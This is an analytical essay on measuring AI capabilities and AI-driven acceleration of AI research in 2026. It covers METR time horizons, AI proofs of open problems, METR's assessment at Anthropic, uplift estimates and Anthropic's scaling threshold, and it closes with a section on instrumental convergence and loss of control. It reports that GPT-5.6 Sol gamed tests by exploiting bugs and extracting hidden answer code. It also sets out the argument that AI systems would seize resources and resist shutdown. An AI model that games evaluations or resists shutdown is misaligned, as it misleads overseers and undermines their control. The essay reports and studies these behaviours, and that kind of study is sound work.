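The method is harder to apply to long tasks because timing people on them is slow and expensive. For the version of the test released in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, the task length at which its success curve crosses 50% also lies beyond most of the data. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

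Cheating has made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

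In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart. The new test includes much longer tasks, but METR again had to estimate how long people would need for them, so "about a working week" is a rough figure.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimate for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so even an error that large would hardly change the outlook.

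Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold gain. The chart's scale works well above 30 minutes, the range that matters now.

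The more serious problem is that the tasks are cleaner than real work. They are self-contained and have clear goals, and the people METR timed on them knew no more about the background than a new hire would. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test on it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to estimate the gap between AI's test results and its performance in real work, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is comparing real work with extrapolations, so these figures don't measure an error by METR. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if performance in real work improved as fast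 as test scores, it would lag by a year and a half. A lag that short does little to ease concerns about the next decade. But Naam also finds that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months is a short period, but if that continues, the lag will keep growing.

### Puzzles and proofs

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new on the spot. Its small, game-like environments come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. With software adapted to OpenAI's models,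 Astra scored 100%.

The 30-point difference for the same model shows that the score depends heavily on the software around it. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which most jobs lack. Still, developers reached a perfect score only eight months after the launch, and memorised text is unlikely to explain it, because the test's designers built the environments to be unfamiliar.

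Mathematics has the strictest checks. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem shows how much AI can do and how hard it can be to assign credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for determining whether a fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Under the official wording, an answer may include a smooth outside force that pushes the fluid. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen under such a force.

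Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies seeing the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the two months before could not have influenced its model. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. The Fields medalist Terence Tao wrote about it that month.

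The theorem holds regardless of who is right about whether the agents invented the method or carried out someone else's very quickly. The answer matters for self-improvement, because a company whose agents only carry out ideas quickly still depends on people to come up with them.

That doubt applies less to other results. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that had also been checked in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are impractical to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

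AI can also do the laborious work of checking proofs. Dozens of AI agents, directed by staff at Axiom Math, took 24 days to convert the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is about 15,000 pages long, into a form that a computer can verify. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

People had chosen every one of these problems long beforehand, and a proof assistant can't tell whether a theorem is worth proving, so these results are no evidence that AI can choose good questions. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object that mathematicians want understanding, and that solutions are only a proxy for it.

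### Paid work and known facts

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary employment because it uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index was introduced, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

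The best model still falls short of the professional on most projects, but the score has risen about 16-fold in 13 months. Because people judge the work, this is evidence against the view that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers. However, freelance projects have a written brief and a finished product to inspect. A job in which half the work is finding out what the client needs would be harder, and the index includes little work of that kind.

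Leading models also guess when they don't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it has either given a wrong answer or admitted that it doesn't know. The "hallucination rate" is the share of these failures that are wrong answers. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

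The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to. A model that knew 90% of the answers and had a hallucination rate of 59% would be wrong on about 6% of all questions, though a user couldn't tell which ones. Google's low figures suggest that language models don't have to guess this much, and that developers could do more about it.

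Narayanan draws a related distinction between capability (whether a system can do a task) and reliability (whether it does the task every time). In his measurements, reliability has improved more slowly than capability. The difference matters most in long projects, where errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will get twenty steps in a row right only 36% of the time.

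METR's data are mixed on this point. METR describes the trends for its 50% and 80% horizons as very similar, but readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that when the 50% horizon jumped with Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon stayed close to its earlier trend. Some of them thought this was due to noise in the 50% figure, which is possible.

### What is left of the stochastic parrot

Language models' 2026 proofs of open problems refute a common reading of the term "stochastic parrot", from Bender and colleagues' 2021 paper, that these models can only recombine text they have seen. A system limited in this way might write fluently about known mathematics, but it should fail on open problems, because no text contains the answer. One could reply that every proof recombines known steps, but that is equally true of proofs by people, so it doesn't distinguish language models from mathematicians.

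In *「超知能」近づく？* (roughly, "Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?"), an article about the summer of 2026, Gebru and Bender argue that experts who examined the mathematical results found them less novel than they had first appeared. Buckmaster's account makes it reasonable to question the novelty of the Navier–Stokes result. But Gebru and Bender's argument doesn't fit what Moshkovitz said about the Unique Games proof, which came later.

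The claim failed partly because the technology changed. The 2021 paper was about systems that learn from text alone. Developers now also train models on problems whose solutions can be checked, which gives the models feedback on whether their attempts worked.

A correct proof doesn't settle whether the system that produced it intends or understands anything, so the philosophical part of the argument, about meaning, still applies. Bender and colleagues' practical warning about fluent text does too, because a wrong answer from a model that guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer looks just like a right one.

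### Tests of research skill

None of these tests is about AI research itself. METR has tested this more directly by evaluating models before their release. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, sent a questionnaire, interviewed an employee and had ten working days to run its own tests. One test involved open-ended research and a written report, and another asked the model to assess conceptual arguments. Later in September, METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 on five tasks and tried to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing Opus 5.5.

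One of the tasks METR gave both models was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun. According to 4o4-ai, entrants in the public contest train a small language model on eight high-end chips, and the fastest run to reach a fixed standard of text prediction wins. The contest is a small-scale version of the work AI companies do.

METR (2026) gave its clearest verdict on the next model, Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because it did so well on the restricted speedrun. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the comparison also applies to Mythos 5.1. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. These evaluations rely heavily on what Anthropic chose to share. METR drafted the summaries and approved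 the final wording, but Anthropic could review and edit them.

Other contests also show quick progress on this kind of problem. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 unattended runs by 18 models on a variant focused on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting score and the target, Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. Fable 5 had closed about 41% after one day, so it made half its gains in the following week. In METR's July test, by contrast, agents stopped improving after spending a few thousand dollars, although the two contests aren't the same. The Prime Intellect figures are each model's best results, and METR (2026) warns that reports of AI breakthroughs on such problems favour the successes.

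People also get more done with the newer models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing the model alone. The study used only one task, which was again scored by running time.

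AI can do safety research of this kind too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good news for people who fear that safety work will fall behind, but researchers had already identified the ten failures and worked out how to measure them. An agent would have no score to improve for failures nobody has found yet, which are the ones that worry people most.

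Models do much worse at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and compared their choices with experts' choices. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

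With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way. So the original 60% was barely better than guessing, and the rerun is weak evidence that newer models are worse. The gap between models and humans is probably too large to be luck. But the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which would succeed. If the experts favor the same fashionable ideas, a model would score lower for not favoring them too.

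METR found a similar weakness with other tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

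### Can a computer check AI research?

Models are strongest on tasks where a computer can check whether they succeeded, because developers can then train them on millions of attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and suggests that it may therefore not be general. How far AI can take over AI research therefore depends on how much of that research a computer can check.

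Much of AI research produces results that seem easy to check, such as how long a training run took and how well the model predicts text. But testing an idea in AI research can take much more computing power than checking a proof. Lean can verify a proof on ordinary computers, while testing a training method means training a model. Methods that help small models may not help large ones, so the final check can require as much computing power as a full training run.

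An agent can also raise its score without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it searched for hidden answers. This is very hard to do when a proof assistant verifies the result, but benchmarks leave plenty of room for it, so someone has to check how the agent got its score.

AI does worst on tests of judgment about what to try. This weakness matters less to a company with chips to spare, which could run two competing proposals and keep the one that works. When chips are scarce, every badly chosen experiment takes the place of a better one, and good judgment becomes more valuable as AI produces more ideas to choose from. Since companies already spend most of their research computing on experiments, people with good judgment look hard to replace for now.

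The gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its judgment may not last. Newsroom America reports that METR now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below". This progress is slower than the progress on checkable tasks. AI can also speed up research without good judgment while people still supply it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI has already done so.

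## Measurements of AI research inside the companies

In 2026, METR looked inside Anthropic to find out what AI had contributed to research there. Finding this out requires looking inside a company, because tests of finished models suggest only what AI could contribute.

Research uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster model capabilities improve than in an earlier period. The acceleration is smaller than the uplift because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and because part of each model's improvement comes from training it on more chips.

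### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models and were not given access to them.

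On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Central estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
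| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, Anthropic made in one year the progress that would previously have taken roughly two. The confidence interval covers only the noise in the scores under one method of analysis. The wider range comes from choices that any analyst has to make, and its lower end, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration.

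METR suggests two interpretations of the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to trust the figure less.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

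METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

### How the index works

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two. At first every model fails it, and later every model passes. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by giving each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assuming that scores follow a curve like the one METR uses for time horizons:

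expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *s* measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability *C* equals a benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50% on it. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known scores at once. Models from 2024 and 2026 can then be placed on the same scale even if they have few tests in common, because models in between took both the old tests and the new ones.

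Any one model's score is uncertain, but the trend across many models is firmer. Epoch AI puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with a range of about 130 to 139, and the version from four months earlier at 130.0. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads METR's chart as showing that Anthropic's models have lately gained about 29 points a year. The earlier rate must therefore have been about 15.

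AECI also covers unreleased models, which METR dates by the day when most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models, and otherwise kept its old pace. One can still argue for that explanation from the public models alone. Mowshowitz also notes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

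The index doesn't capture abilities that benchmarks miss, above all the judgment about what to try, on which models did so poorly in other tests. METR says the link between AECI and broader real-world ability is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated. When models get nearly everything right on most of them, a new model's score depends on the few that remain hard, and a quirk in one of those can distort the whole trend. Kinniment and colleagues raise the same concern in the title of their November update, calling these capabilities "harder to measure".

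### The redacted evidence

Other evidence persuaded METR more than AECI did. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could describe only the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

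So the public has to trust METR on a good deal, which METR regrets. There are some reasons for concern. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer; a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

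However, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who makes detailed forecasts of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who change their minds after seeing confidential data deserve more trust than people whose expectations it confirms. Mowshowitz also backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than METR read the evidence.

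The redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can inspect the AECI trend and dispute it, but there is almost no public evidence beyond METR's judgment that AI caused most of the speed-up. Critics have focused on that causal claim.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers a simple rival explanation. The best scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's models accounted for almost all of the change. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster in late 2025, by about the same factor.

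Nobody credited coding agents with the first bend, because they weren't good enough then. Nostalgebraist questions crediting them with the second, since Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If reasoning training had doubled the pace and AI had then doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, but it isn't.

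This is a strong objection, and METR partly accepts it by saying that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. But METR's claim is about why progress is still fast a year later. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to maintain a faster pace, and AI could have supplied that effort. A new training method might also keep producing gains for more than a year, though. A second upward bend in Anthropic's trend would favor the AI explanation, because a single change of method could not easily explain it. Anthropic's redactions include METR's own reasons for preferring that explanation.

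Outside data don't settle the matter either. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four trends in AI capability, including METR's time horizons. It fitted several shapes to the data: a straight line, meaning no acceleration; two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which is roughly nostalgebraist's picture; and curves that keep getting steeper, as one would expect if AI were speeding up its own development. The recent gains are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which fits the reasoning-model explanation, since reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer. But a study from April provides little evidence about the months when METR thinks AI mattered most.

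Another part of the speed-up came from people. Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, was a large jump over its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company had interviewed the researchers involved to make sure. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the models on either side fitted well if the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. This is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than 1.9. With so few models on the chart, it is hard to say which drawing is better.

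The third objection is that companies also need chips to test ideas, and METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments, and that the added chips would then explain some of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

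It seems that Anthropic wouldn't have bought the extra chips if AI had not made its researchers faster, which would make AI a cause of the whole 80%, part of it indirectly. But Tadepalli's division matters more for policy. If chips for experiments account for much of the acceleration, a government could slow it by restricting them, without having to control how researchers use AI.

### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

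If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Cotra is employed by METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The inference has three steps:

1. **From capabilities to methods.** A model's capability depends on its training compute and on compute multipliers, the improvements in methods that give the same capability for less compute. Training compute has kept growing at its old pace, so for overall progress to double, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. (They would have to triple their pace if they used to supply half of all progress, and to speed up 2.5 times if they supplied two thirds.) To allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
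2. **From methods to labour.** Finding better methods takes researchers and chips. If the two matter equally and the chips haven't changed, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The uplift is therefore 4 to 9.
3. **From the start of the speed-up to now.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to add more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift is around 10, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

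Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. It would not be the same as turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way.

The second step carries the argument. It assumes the Cobb-Douglas form, with no hard limit from chips, and gives labour a weight of one half. Other weights give very different answers:

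| Weight of labour in research | Uplift needed if methods improve twice as fast | Uplift needed if methods improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 8 | 27 |
| One half (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Two thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The less labour matters to AI research, the larger the uplift has to be to explain the acceleration. Someone who thinks that chips are the main constraint must therefore either believe in an enormous uplift or conclude that something other than AI caused much of the acceleration. If labour has a weight of one third, another cause looks more sensible to me than a 27-fold uplift. Tadepalli's point also greatly changes the required uplift, because an uplift of only 2 to 3 would be enough for the second step if Anthropic's experiment chips increased in proportion to its effective labour.

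Cotra is reassured about the estimate because Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12. But these are impressions, and earlier impressions of this kind have been badly wrong.

Cotra's larger fear is that the uplift will compound as better models speed up work on their successors. A doubled pace doesn't show that this will happen, because in the growth model, a feedback loop with half the strength it needs to sustain itself would also eventually double the pace, but not increase it further.

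### Eight times as much code

Code is easier to count than research. Anthropic reported in its post *When AI builds itself* that its contributors merged (added to the company's shared codebase) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

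Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that coding and other research work combine in the Cobb-Douglas form. The research uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8, rather than 8.

One might expect the answer to depend heavily on whether extra code can stand in for thinking, writing and the rest of the job. Kwa shows that it hardly does:

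| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers soon have all the code they need and turn to other things. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time. If code is a good replacement, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to reach eight times the output. The uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases, but it falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 when Kwa assumes that AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code.

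The estimate still depends on its other inputs. Kwa is very uncertain about how much of their time researchers used to spend coding but assumes 50% throughout. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share was 30%, and 4.3 if it was 70%.

The code may also be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand. People at METR, for example, have redone a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. If AI makes code 1.5 times as wordy and half of the new code has almost no value, the real increase is less than threefold and the uplift is about 1.6.

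Kwa thinks such effects are unlikely to bring the uplift below 2, and estimates about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Colleagues at METR disagree with him. His best argument is that code per contributor kept rising after AI was already writing most of the code. It went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when Anthropic had Mythos Preview, and 8 times in the spring. A change in style from human to AI code therefore can't explain much of that rise, though more unneeded code still could.

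With Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 are still far apart. Kwa's estimate covers the spring, before Anthropic's later models, so some of the difference may be real growth. It also leaves out help with tasks other than coding. But a fourfold increase in about half a year would be remarkable, and I think it's more likely that Cotra's assumptions are too generous than that the whole increase is real.

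### Asking the researchers

The other easy way to measure uplift is to survey people. The fourfold figure for Anthropic's staff came from such a survey, and METR's wider survey found about a twofold uplift.

Such answers depend on whether the question is about speed or about the value of what people produced. METR (2026) asked about the two separately in its survey, because someone who does a task in a third of the time may be doing a less useful task. METR considers surveys flawed but useful, and says their worst problem is that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) objected to the sample size of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

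METR had reason to be wary of self-reports. In its early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real issues in their projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue. AI made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The 19% figure comes from developers with little experience of AI tools, using models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, but people still quote it as though it described AI today. By February 2026, when METR (2026) reported new data on how AI speeds up developers, developers liked working with AI so much that METR could no longer run a proper randomised comparison with working without it. Their reluctance to work without AI suggests that the tools had become useful, although the developers in the first trial had liked the tools too. METR's later pilot study avoided this problem by comparing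 a new model with an older one, so that every participant had some AI.

The old result is most useful now as a warning that the fourfold and twelvefold figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Anthropic's staff are very unlikely to be slower with AI, because they have far more practice with it than those developers had, and their tools are much better.

### Anthropic's threshold

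Anthropic has tied some of its safety rules to these measurements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

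In April 2026, in the document that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it was "well short of" such a doubling and that the gains were more in engineering than in research judgment. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described an updated threshold and kept the risk from automated research at "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reader's guide to the 186-page report, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating because models had maxed out its best tests of the relevant tasks. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

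Anthropic was less certain in the unredacted version than in public. Brinsa reports that this version gave a central estimate just under 2, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

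The complaint is fair, because nobody can tell 1.97 from 2.03 with uncertainty this large, and a reader of the public version would have thought there was more room below the threshold than Anthropic believed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

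In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment that week and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and specifically not on what it had observed from current ones.

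The policy allows for this because it treats expected acceleration the same as observed acceleration. Anthropic can therefore act on the warning without endorsing METR's estimate for the past year. The policy's wording does not resolve the disagreement about how much credit AI deserves, and Anthropic holds most of the evidence that could resolve it.

The threshold also has a gap. Kwa pointed out in July that it excludes acceleration from compute, so a company could be moving very fast without reaching it. Suppose Anthropic's computing grew eightfold over two years and its research uplift rose to 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, AI would only just have doubled the pace of research, enough to reach the threshold, while overall research would be about five times as fast.

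## Evidence on whether people could lose control

Whether people could lose control of AI depends on how AI systems behave as well as how fast they improve. Philosophers have argued for more than a decade that capable systems would tend to resist control. Since the summer of 2026, there has also been a serious incident to compare with this argument.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. A system that is trying to cure a disease and one that is trying to win at chess would both do better with more computers, and neither would get anywhere once somebody switched it off. Bostrom stated the idea in 2012, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later built it into a longer argument about catastrophe. In outline, the premises are:

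1. Companies will build capable systems that plan toward goals, because such systems are useful.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that nobody intended, since developers can't specify goals precisely or easily check what a system has learned.
3. For almost any goal, resources, access and continued operation make success more likely.
4. Systems pursue whatever makes success more likely, as far as they are able.

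The conclusion is that some systems will take resources and access against people's wishes, and that very capable ones will take so much that people can never regain control.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) grants that power is useful for many goals but denies that an AI system will therefore seize it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system may likewise have several goals, some of which restrain the others. The degree of power-seeking also matters. Most people want to be paid, but few would steal and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. The argument that people could lose control requires AI systems that would accept permanently disempowering humanity to achieve their goals.

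Slightly wrong goals are not enough to make people lose control of an AI. A system that overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. Researchers have documented odder failures, such as a simulated agent that was rewarded when it saw no dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that many such examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, now an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

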